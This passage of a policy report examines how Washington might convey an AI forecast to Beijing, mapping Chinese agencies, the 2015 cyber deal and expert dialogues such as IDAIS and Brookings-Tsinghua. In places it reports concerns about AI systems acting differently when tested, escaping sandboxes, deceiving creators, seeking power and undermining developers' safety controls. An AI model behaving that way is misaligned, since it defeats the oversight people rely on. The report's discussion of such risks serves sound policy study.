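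The term "loss of control" can still mislead. In the English text, it also describes what happens when weapons knowledge spreads, which is a problem of human misuse and doesn't require an AI system to disobey anyone. Researchers at Tsinghua found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese-language literature. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) proposes two senses: a system stops following its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. Americans who raise the subject would do well to describe the event they fear rather than rely on the phrase.

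The framework seems to express Chinese policy rather than being mainly for show abroad. Sheehan and Singer conclude that its main audience is domestic, and the standards work that followed each version supports them. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grading. The timing of the second version also points to a domestic audience, though less strongly. TC260 and CNCERT released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and China presented a different initiative at the UN General Assembly the following week. The framework does appear to be meant partly for foreign readers, since its drafters tied the first version to China's Global AI Governance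 Initiative and both versions came with an official English translation.

However, the framework is not binding, and labelling falls far short of stopping a runaway agent. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes the growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese ideas of safety are converging with their own, and names Sheehan among those who see signs of it. The dispute is partly about the Chinese term *anquan*, which means both safety and security and in official use readily includes the security of Party rule. Sheehan and Singer themselves note that control of political content has driven the binding rules so far, and they expect that to continue. Both sides have good evidence because they are looking at different layers of the system. TC260's experts have described dangers that would also worry an American evaluator, while the director of the agency above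 them still writes mainly about the online environment.

### What each body controls, knows and cannot deliver

The last column of the table is partly a judgement from mandates, since Beijing does not publish the limits of its agencies' authority.

| Body | What it controls | What it knows | What it cannot deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai Qi and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Direction of internet and AI regulation; Xi's office | Threat assessments from the CAC and security channels | Regular working talks with foreigners |
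| Ding Xuexiang and the Central Science and Technology Commission | Science strategy and major state technology programmes | China's research priorities and technological weak points | Security policy or regulation of models |
| He Lifeng | Economic talks with Washington; informal influence at the NDRC | American negotiators and their aims | Technical judgement of a forecast; orders to the security services |
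| Zhang Guoqing | Industrial policy and state-owned assets | Computing hardware and industrial capacity | Rules on the release of models |
| CAC | Registration, security assessment and binding AI rules | How Chinese models perform in mandatory tests, mostly of content | Leadership of economic or foreign policy |
| NDRC | The AI Plus plan, investment and reported coordination of ministries | Data centres, spending and the spread of AI | Its own evaluation of frontier models |
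| MOST | Research funding and advice to the science commission | Scientific trends and long-term strategy | Enforcement against developers |
| MIIT | Industrial uses, many standards and certification | Deployment in companies | Political direction across ministries |
| MFA | China's official voice on AI abroad | Diplomacy and multilateral negotiation | Compliance by domestic agencies |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade measures | Supply chains and American restrictions | A final decision in strategic cases |
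| Ministry of Finance | Public money and some contact with the US Treasury | Economic diplomacy | AI policy |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing of networks and company cybersecurity | Cybercrime and weaknesses in deployed systems | National AI strategy |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence and some cyber testing | Vulnerabilities and, probably, the hacking abilities of models | Open technical exchange |
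| Central Military Commission | Military uses of AI | Military value of commercial breakthroughs | Commitments through a civilian dialogue |
| TC260 and CNCERT | Drafting of cybersecurity and AI standards; incident response | Risk categories, test methods and cyber incidents | Political commitments |
| CAICT | Testing and certification for MIIT | Practical evaluation and industry practice | Decisions on what may be released |
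| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own models and research | Frontier capabilities and risks at first hand | Commitments by the state or by other developers |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Its own research | Extreme risks and UN debates | Government policy |
| Tsinghua's institutes | Their own research and meetings | Both countries' policy debates | Any assurance that leaders will act on advice |
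| CnAISDA | A network of expert institutions | Whatever its members share | Model tests of its own or official commitments |

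## Who the counterpart should be: senior political leads, technical agencies or diplomats

An American official who wants to explain an AI forecast to Beijing has to choose between people who can act on it and people who can check it. Washington could deal with a senior political leader and let that leader bring in the ministries, match each subject to the agency that handles it, or work through China's diplomats. Any American preference is only a starting point because, as Sheehan points out, Beijing will negotiate over its own delegation and over which Americans it wants to meet.

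### Bessent and He Lifeng

The argument for starting with senior political leaders is that Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders. What MOST accepts in a meeting does not bind the CAC, and neither can tell the NDRC how to spend money. But a forecast that AI will soon change research, employment and hacking is relevant to all of them, so someone above them has to ask for a common response and be able to raise the matter with Xi.

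Sheehan writes that the people in the Chinese system best placed to deal with Americans often lack power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to do so. He Lifeng comes closest to being an exception, at least in economic policy. Sheehan considers him the most logical counterpart for Bessent, and would have the NDRC lead the working delegation because of its reported coordinating role and its ties to He Lifeng.

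Approval from the top also makes it safer for lower officials to talk. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said at an event there on 6 October that even a limited official dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If an American evaluator then invites a Chinese specialist to compare test methods, the specialist can point to the leadership's decision.

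### What a Politburo envoy achieved in 2015

The US-China cyber agreement of September 2015 is the closest test of this approach. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers, many of them in the army, stole their designs and trade secrets. Working-level talks had failed. When the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, Beijing suspended the two governments' cyber working group. In August 2015, a month before Xi was due in Washington, the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions.

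Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, a Politburo member who headed the Party commission overseeing the police, the courts and the state security service. Meng spent about four days in Washington in early September meeting officials from several of the agencies concerned. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and they set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. The deal did not cover spying for national security, which is probably one reason they reached it so fast.

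FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it reported that the break-ins it attributed to them had fallen by about 90 per cent over two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Meng's trip, and FireEye gave some of the credit to Xi's reorganisation of the army and to the American indictments and threats of sanctions. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, and it thought the remaining hackers had become more selective. Meng's visit may have made the decline last, but it is hard to credit the visit with more.

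The improvement lasted two or three years. The ministerial dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and the first Trump administration and Beijing reaffirmed the commitments in October 2017. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said publicly that China was violating the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems.

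The precedent supports using senior leads for AI only if they have authority over the bodies that must change their behaviour. Meng had authority over the police and the state security service, though not the army. He Lifeng has no comparable authority over the regulator or the security services. For rules on AI models, the nearest equivalent to Meng would be Cai Qi, who does not negotiate with Washington. Meng also travelled under a threat with a deadline, whereas nobody has to respond to a forecast by a set date. Outsiders also cannot measure how many Chinese planners have taken a forecast seriously, whereas American security firms could count break-ins from outside.

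### AI inside the trade talks

Pairing Bessent with He Lifeng has put AI inside the trade talks, because they are the two countries' trade negotiators. The Chinese commerce ministry promised to keep in close contact on follow-up work under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times. The same statement covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

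Discussing AI in the trade talks has advantages because the negotiators meet often, have deadlines, and can reach both presidents. The first official conversation about AI might have happened much later if it had required a separate meeting.

The obvious drawback is that a tariff dispute can end talks about AI. When the two sides met in New York in September, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were both due to expire on 10 November, as Stanciuc reported. The leaders then extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce lapses, a forecast about AI will be just as relevant, but the people who were supposed to discuss it may stop meeting.

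AI also competes with other issues for negotiators' time. A person on the Chinese negotiating side said time had been very tight in September, so the two countries would take up specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the remark in a post that the financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The remark may refer to the whole state visit, not only the trade round. Still, later events fit the concern that AI is being crowded out. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and Ng reported plans for its farm group to meet soon, but there is no comparable public record of the AI round due the same month. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start with something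 easy to build trust. That is sensible advice for trade negotiators, but it puts AI behind easier issues.

Suspicion about motives is the more serious problem for anyone conveying a forecast. The Straits Times reported that Bessent's November speech to NCUSCR moved from the dangers of advanced models to tariff cuts, farm purchases and market access for American companies. A Chinese listener who hears all of this from one negotiator has good reason to wonder what concession the AI warning is meant to win. Keeping chip controls off the agenda, as Greer did in September, does not remove that suspicion, because both sides know about the controls.

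Bessent and He Lifeng could limit the damage by giving a technical working group its own meeting schedule and keeping it out of the trade communiqués. They would still provide political cover, but the group's next meeting would not depend on progress in trade disputes such as the one over soybeans.

### A counterpart for each subject

Sheehan suggests which Chinese agencies could fill such a group. The United States would talk to the CAC and its subordinate bodies about mandatory testing and standards, to the NDRC about AI policy as a whole, to MOST about AI's scientific trajectory and long-term effects, and to MIIT about industrial uses. The MFA and the Party commission above it would handle international governance. The agencies would sit in one delegation, and Sheehan does not intend this arrangement to rival the Bessent-He pairing. The CAC might lead a working group on testing, though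 Sheehan doubts it would lead the whole delegation.

When the subject of a dialogue matches the agency, the listener can ask useful questions. China Daily reported that at the Brookings event, Sheehan suggested comparing notes on how to evaluate the risk of losing control and how to test systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run risky models, that the models can't escape. A vice premier would have little to contribute to that discussion, but someone who drafts test standards for TC260 may have worked on the same problems recently.

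How much rank matters depends on what one expects dialogue to achieve. Sheehan believes that, for now, the most important safety measures will be domestic ones that each country takes for its own reasons, and that few will take the form "we do this because you promised to do it too". On that view, it is more useful to talk to the officials who write China's rules than to a leader who can sign a joint text. Someone who thinks safety requires mutual commitments would prefer the leader. The evidence so far favours Sheehan, since the two governments have made few joint commitments on AI, while China has issued many domestic rules.

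James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is more sceptical but reaches a similar conclusion. At the same event, Lewis said arms control was not a suitable framework, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

Technical counterparts also present problems. The CAC is inexperienced with foreign officials. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily hear this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Holding separate conversations with each agency can also lead to inconsistent reports. If MOST hears that AI will transform science and the CAC hears that agents are escaping from their sandboxes, their leaders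 may receive two reports that seem to describe different technologies.

### Letting the diplomats lead

A foreign ministry can prevent some of that drift. The MFA can convene other agencies, keep a record, draft language that both governments will accept, and arrange the next meeting when the last one went badly. Sheehan thinks the ministry's Department of Arms Control would probably lead the delegation if the NDRC did not. Diplomats would also separate AI talks from the timing of tariff negotiations, which may be the best practical argument for choosing them.

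They would have an obvious partner in the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, which deals with escalation, strategic stability and emerging technology. Asia Society calls the bureau the natural home for the arms-control side of a dialogue, but doubts that an arms-control framework would work for talks about how companies test and release commercial models, because so much money is at stake.

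However, the MFA lacks authority at home and would tend to steer the talks towards its multilateral projects. Given Kratsios's objection to global governance, an agenda built around the United Nations could take up the whole meeting before anyone reached the forecast.

Beijing may not have given the foreign ministry the lead. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Beijing Daily. Spokespeople often deflect questions, so one answer proves little, but a ministry running the dialogue would have had less reason to refer the reporter elsewhere. Two weeks earlier, the commerce ministry had also described the September talks as part of its own mechanism.

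### Expertise without authority

Whichever counterpart the United States chooses, it faces what Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap, the split between those who can evaluate a model and those with power over it. To manage frontier AI, a government has to test models, judge the threat to national security, weigh the effects on industry, handle diplomacy and make political decisions. No single body in Washington or Beijing does all of this.

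The gap can stall talks even when both leaders want them. Suppose the presidents endorse cooperation on dangerous models and their delegations meet. The delegations must decide which models count as dangerous, but the senior officials in the room do not know. They refer the question home, where several agencies claim part of it and none can settle it, so the next meeting begins without an answer. Asia Society concludes that endorsement by leaders without institutions to support it produces "a channel, not a process".

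Asia Society does not claim that the gap explains everything, and accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. The Geneva talks are consistent with its argument, but also with the simpler explanation that the two governments distrusted each other and disagreed about chips. One round of talks is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The gap also matters less for discussing a forecast than for reaching an agreement, because a delegation needs both authority and expertise to set a threshold, while a leader can listen to a forecast with a competent adviser present.

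Asia Society hopes that the dialogue will push China to concentrate its testing capacity in fewer institutions with real powers. CnAISDA's origins suggest a more modest result, because foreign demand produced a counterpart but probably not one with new authority. In 2024 China wanted to join a new international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts said it would need its own institute even to be considered. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy then competed for control of the institute. After months of debate, Beijing settled on an association of existing organisations.

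### Who could speak for Washington

A Chinese official planning the same meeting would find the American side just as confusing. Bessent has the president's confidence and can contact He Lifeng directly. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

For a while it looked as if Bessent might get wider authority. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported on 22 September that he was a candidate for the White House's top AI job. Less than two weeks later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. Its other named members are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott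 Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the named members comes from the Treasury, the State Department or the Commerce Department, though the list may be incomplete.

Clayton coordinates AI policy in Washington, but Bessent discusses it with China, so Beijing could reasonably wonder whether a forecast from Bessent is the administration's view or his own. Sending Clayton instead would be worse, because Chinese officials would see a warning from the head of American intelligence as an intelligence operation.

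Asia Society describes CAISI as the government's largest store of expertise on evaluating frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let it examine advanced systems. Its political position is much weaker than its technical one. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic, and replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. In June administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for now. CAISI also assesses Chinese models, sometimes in a politicised setting, which makes it an awkward counterpart for Beijing.

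Security agencies have more weight. The NSA can assess what a model might do to a computer network, and it will insist on a large role in any American review system. But its director also commands the military's cyber forces, and Asia Society doubts that the agency belongs in the first rounds with China. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body, has pushed to lead domestically, although its remit covers network defence far more than model behaviour.

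The Energy Department is a less obvious candidate but has a better record of testing. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks such weapons may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to acquire them. The department's specialists could explain this danger very well, but their testing experience would not equip them to say how soon AI will automate research.

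An executive order of 2 June 2026 began to connect some of these bodies. Under it, the security agencies work with CAISI and use a secret benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release, but does not require them to. This may help officials convey a forecast to Beijing by letting them see what is coming a month earlier than before, but they will see it mainly through cyber tests, and they cannot show Beijing the secret benchmark.

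The White House science office under Kratsios would be the best match for MOST in talks about the technology's long-term course. Asia Society has not seen Kratsios put much effort into governing frontier models. He could still take part, because the two sides could discuss how AI will affect science without negotiating over governance, which would respect the limit he has set.

No American official currently has both the authority and the technical knowledge to speak about where AI is going. The most credible approach would probably be for Bessent to deliver a written forecast that Clayton's group has cleared, and for CAISI's staff to defend it under questioning. The AI laboratories would have to help write it, since small teams inside them know the newest systems best.

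### Routing one message

Suppose Washington wants to warn Beijing that AI systems may soon do most AI research, and to share its test evidence. CAISI might have tested AI agents and human researchers on the same research tasks, such as repairing training code or designing and running an experiment, with the same time and computing power. The file for Beijing would contain the scores and costs of successive models and a frank account of where the agents failed.

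The US government would probably never share some of the test material abroad. A good test of AI research ability is useful to anyone trying to build an automated researcher, because developers can train models to do well on it. The security agencies might release the results but withhold the tasks, which would make any claim based on them harder to check.

**He Lifeng's office** could put a one-page summary before Xi and ask the ministries for their opinions more easily than any ministry could, but it could not judge the evidence. Its staff would naturally look for a demand behind the warning, so the summary should contain no request and be sent separately from any trade documents.

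The **NDRC** could work out what the forecast means for data centres, electricity, employment and the AI Plus plan. It could also collect the ministries' replies, if its coordinating role works as described. But its planners might treat an American warning about the speed of AI progress as a reason to invest faster in computing power, because if AI can do AI research, a country with more computing power gets more research.

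**MOST** could ask competent scientists whether the message is true, which is the most important step. It could compare the American scores with results from Chinese laboratories, then write an assessment for the Central Science and Technology Commission. Sheehan calls MOST a key node for such messages because it now advises the leadership on the broad direction of science and technology, which includes forecasts about automated research. MOST can pass on such a forecast as it is, while other bodies would have to translate it into investment, regulation or diplomacy before they could use it. Sheehan bases his view on the ministry's formal position and on what people in China told him about its role, not on a known example of an American message taking this route. MOST also funds research, so it too might respond by paying for more automation.

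The **CAC, with TC260**, could have TC260's experts write their own research tasks, run them on Chinese models and see whether the same trend appears. Chinese officials would trust that result far more than any American chart, and nobody would have to hand over a model. If the trend held, TC260 could add automated research to its standards and the CAC could ask developers to report on it. The CAC's leaders might still see the subject as remote from their main work on online content.

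China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) could put the message on record, arrange a second meeting and agree on a translation that doesn't turn a claim about particular tasks and dates into a remark about "super intelligence". But its diplomats could not tell the leadership whether the claim was sound, and they might well reply to the United States with a statement on fair access to the technology for developing countries.

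These routes work better together. If Bessent gave the summary to He Lifeng while American scientists took the full file to MOST and TC260, their experts could answer from the evidence instead of guessing when He Lifeng's staff asked whether the Americans were serious.

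## The case for expert channels and what they have produced

Chinese experts who had already argued about AI with Americans would give He Lifeng's staff a better answer. Such arguments mostly happen in unofficial meetings. The best-documented series of these meetings began in 2019, more than four years before the Geneva talks, and continued after the official channel lapsed.

The people who run these meetings make modest claims for them. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House technology official, told Ryan Hass that experts can look for overlap between two countries' policies while both governments keep "total deniability". A government can adopt an idea, take part of it or disown it. Edelman also said that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. He hoped that experts bring better ideas, but did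 not claim that they have more access than diplomats. He said the meetings are also meant to help each side understand where the technology is heading.

The Chinese hosts make a similar case. At a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian said that governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly, so scholars should do the research beforehand. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao said that the unofficial talks had "continued quietly" while relations worsened, although Xiao had told the webinar that new sanctions made the meetings harder.

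### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a dialogue on AI in national security. Xiao traces it to a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying about holding talks. The first round followed in October. The teams had met nine times by February 2024 and held their fourteenth round in February 2026. The two governments met once during those five additional rounds.

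Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said people in both capitals were then talking about an AI arms race. The organisers feared each government would see the other investing, assume the worst and invest more. They also thought rules on nuclear weapons had emerged between two powers before spreading to others, and hoped rules on AI might develop the same way.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole said that this took pressure off the conversation, and that dinners and side meetings built personal relationships that survived the move to video calls during the pandemic. Before the early rounds, each team circulated memos on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about failure modes, or how AI systems go wrong.

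He explained that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't know how unreliable military AI is, they may expect China to deploy it carelessly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. A memo showing that the Chinese experts understand the problem weakens the argument for cutting corners. Meserole believes the memos helped rebut people who wanted to rush AI into military use, but there is no public record that they changed a decision.

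Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, designed many of the dialogue's exercises. The exercises began as short hypothetical cases meant to get participants away from their scripts. The cases covered accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation and, surprisingly early, nuclear weapons. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side, trying to stop an AI mistake from escalating into a larger war. Schneider wrote the cases so that nobody could tell whose system had failed.

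The two teams took turns proposing scenarios. Schneider said the differences between their proposals showed what each side considered most dangerous. This technique would suit a forecast well, because experts who disagree about whether AI agents will soon run most AI research can still work out what both governments should do if that starts to happen.

The dialogue's terminology work has produced the most text. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue says that by February 2023 the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and that 25 had reached "joint interpretation". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes something looser than a set of agreed definitions. When the teams discussed their first six terms in Munich in February 2024, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", they compared the definitions their governments'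 agencies had published and did not try to merge them.

The terminology group ended up with two parallel glossaries, one by each country's experts. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the group in 2023, said that discussing a phrase such as "meaningful human control" showed where the two sides' ideas of risk differ and why. By June 2026, each side had published three reports on terminology.

The interim report of April 2024 is much less substantive. It lists risks that few specialists would dispute, including unpredictable systems, biased algorithms and misuse by terrorists, and announces a planned publication on how to design military scenarios. Members of both delegations, including Sisson, later wrote the paper *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

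The list of the Chinese team may be the most informative part of the interim report. It names 17 people, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Only one, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, is listed as running an engineering laboratory. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". They could be serving officials, who would make the talks more useful for passing on a message, or just people who value their privacy.

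The two teams disagreed about where AI is heading. At the 2025 webinar, Hass said that the Chinese participants had seemed more sceptical about whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, would arrive. Dong agreed that there was a gap and offered two explanations. The first was that Chinese philosophical tradition treats intelligence as something people accumulate through experience and never complete, and the second was that many Chinese companies were working on practical applications. The second explanation is easier to check and probably accounts for more of the gap.

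By June 2026 Lu Chuanying, another member of the Chinese team, had written in the Tsinghua collection that AGI had become an issue of "paramount strategic importance". This is one scholar's view, and the progress of AI models since 2025 could explain it without the dialogue. Lu also argued that states should do more than support or regulate AGI development. An American who convinces a Chinese expert that AGI is near may therefore strengthen the case for a larger Chinese programme.

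The dialogue's agenda has also shifted from weapons, where it started, to the general-purpose models that a US forecast would be about, which now take up much of its time. At the round in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, more than 40 attendees discussed what "loss of control" means, how to grade AI risks, and misuse by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). They also discussed alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

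The hosts' main claim to influence is the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the dialogue had found agreement. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and traced the leaders' progress to the "common glossary". The record shows only that the experts had the idea before the presidents announced it. Brookings published the experts' agreement on human control of nuclear decisions in April 2024, seven months before Lima. But the Pentagon had made the same commitment for American forces in its 2022 nuclear review, and officials could have taken the wording from there.

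### The scientists' statements

Most participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, started the dialogues in October 2023 with Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings: near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026.

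Each meeting has produced a consensus statement. Near Oxford, the scientists called on governments to register advanced models, require outside audits and have procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe systems (IDAIS 2023). In Beijing, they proposed red lines, asking governments to prohibit developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good" and recommended emergency agreements between states and research on verifying developers' safety claims.

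IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that on the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". IDAIS does not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm at a meeting commits them to little. Sixteen months later in Shanghai, the scientists declared that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' safety controls. Developers had thus crossed one of the red lines, or come close to crossing it, before any government had enforced it.

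The London statement is the most useful for conveying where AI is heading because it contains a forecast with a specific time frame. The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They also reported that in two years, frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended biology questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in Chinese and English.

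In April 2027, anyone can check whether the cyber forecast was right. Until then, an American official can show Chinese counterparts a warning that Yao and Zhang signed, which should be harder to dismiss as a ruse than one written in Washington.

The London proposals are also more specific than the earlier ones. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make these thresholds binding, whereas the American executive order of June 2026 only encourages early access. For open models, the scientists recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, much as TC260's drafters had proposed in 2025. They cautioned that filtering would slow the spread of such knowledge but would not be a lasting solution by itself.

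IDAIS has brought in people who build and test models. Signatories of the Beijing statement included the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, two major Chinese developers. Signatories in Shanghai included an Anthropic researcher, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and two people from CAICT, MIIT's testing institute. By signing, these individuals accepted the warnings, but their employers made no promises.

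### The digital economy dialogue

NCUSCR and the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund, bring together former officials, business people and scholars for a dialogue on the digital economy. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, leads the American side, and Xu Lin of the Green Fund leads the Chinese side. The two sides had held eight rounds by October 2025. They discuss AI along with subjects such as semiconductors, data and electric vehicles. The participants' view of AI changed over the last three consensus texts, which are NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023) and its 2024 and 2025 successors.

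| | December 2023, Suzhou | October 2024, Washington | October 2025, Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI | Early stage; avoid overregulation | Early stage; more advanced models and agents expected in 2025 | Accelerating towards general or super intelligence |
| Main safety proposals | A bilingual glossary; exchanges on regulation | A Chinese AI safety institute that joins the international network | Compatible testing methods; a dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts |
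| Official AI talks | Begin before the May 2024 safety summit; add a Track 1.5 process | Continue and widen them | Start talks on safety and security, with some urgency |
| Advanced chips | No national-security export restrictions on AI chips | Looser controls for civilian use, with checks on users | Permits for uses that do not affect national security |

In two years, the participants went from worrying that governments would regulate AI too early to asking for urgent talks on losing control of it. Nine people, four Chinese and five American, attended all three rounds, so some of them may have changed their minds. But in 2025 the Chinese delegation gained Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, both from Tsinghua's AI governance institute, and Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, and their arrival could explain part of the change in the text.

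The participants disclosed some of their disagreements. In 2023, only the American team asked China to stop preventing foreign business people from leaving the country, and only the Chinese team tied fruitful cooperation on AI to agreements on data and chips. The 2025 text also notes that the two countries use "safety" differently. To get around this, it suggests making test methods compatible without waiting for common standards.

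There is little evidence that governments follow these recommendations. Washington kept its chip controls. China launched CnAISDA four months after the 2024 text proposed a Chinese safety institute, but according to Sheehan, the bureaucracy had been arguing over one for months. Bessent's November 2026 plan to exchange testing practices resembles what the participants had recommended a year earlier, but no public evidence connects the two, and by then testing was an obvious subject for two governments worried about AI incidents.

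### The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue

The Asia Society's dialogue has better political connections than the others. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that the Society held the third round on 25 August 2026 with the Communist Party's International Department, which manages the Party's relations with foreign political parties. Liu Haixing, who heads the department, gave the keynote speech. About 40 people attended, including scholars and staff of government departments and local governments on the Chinese side. The article describes the Americans as figures from strategic and business circles, such as John L. Thornton, the Asia Society's co-chair, and mentions no serving US official.

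AI was one of at least six subjects on which the representatives called for more exchange and cooperation. The others included trade, healthcare, food security, cultural ties and links between provinces and states. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), relying on the state broadcaster, reports that the dialogue began in 2023 and has previously produced proposals for cooperating on technology.

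Neither account mentions a technical paper or a specific AI proposal from the August round. The International Department does not regulate, fund or test AI, so it would be a poor place to defend technical claims about model capabilities. But a month before Xi came to Washington, an American could use the meeting to tell people with Party connections that the administration took AI seriously.

### Concordia AI

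Concordia AI in Beijing works year-round, while the other channels meet once or twice a year. It publishes the English-language newsletter AI Safety in China, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the 2025 Shanghai statement. It has also joined the Partnership on AI, an international non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*.

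Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, keeps foreign readers up to date on a system that few of them can follow in Chinese. In September 2026, it covered warnings by China's AI regulator about loss of control and AI's use in biology, as well as version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework. In October, it covered the prospects for the government talks and China's new AI export controls. An American official preparing for Shenzhen could have used the newsletter to learn which concerns Chinese regulators had already expressed, and started from those.

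Concordia also tests models. It worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on the 2025 risk framework, and its staff contributed to a companion report that evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, listed by The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. It now runs a platform that monitors frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results would give MOST or TC260 a useful check on American claims, because a Chinese organisation produced them.

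At a forum Concordia held during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Bengio, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and others discussed open models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A US forecast that AI will soon do most AI research would therefore concern a subject that prominent Chinese scientists have already discussed publicly with foreigners.

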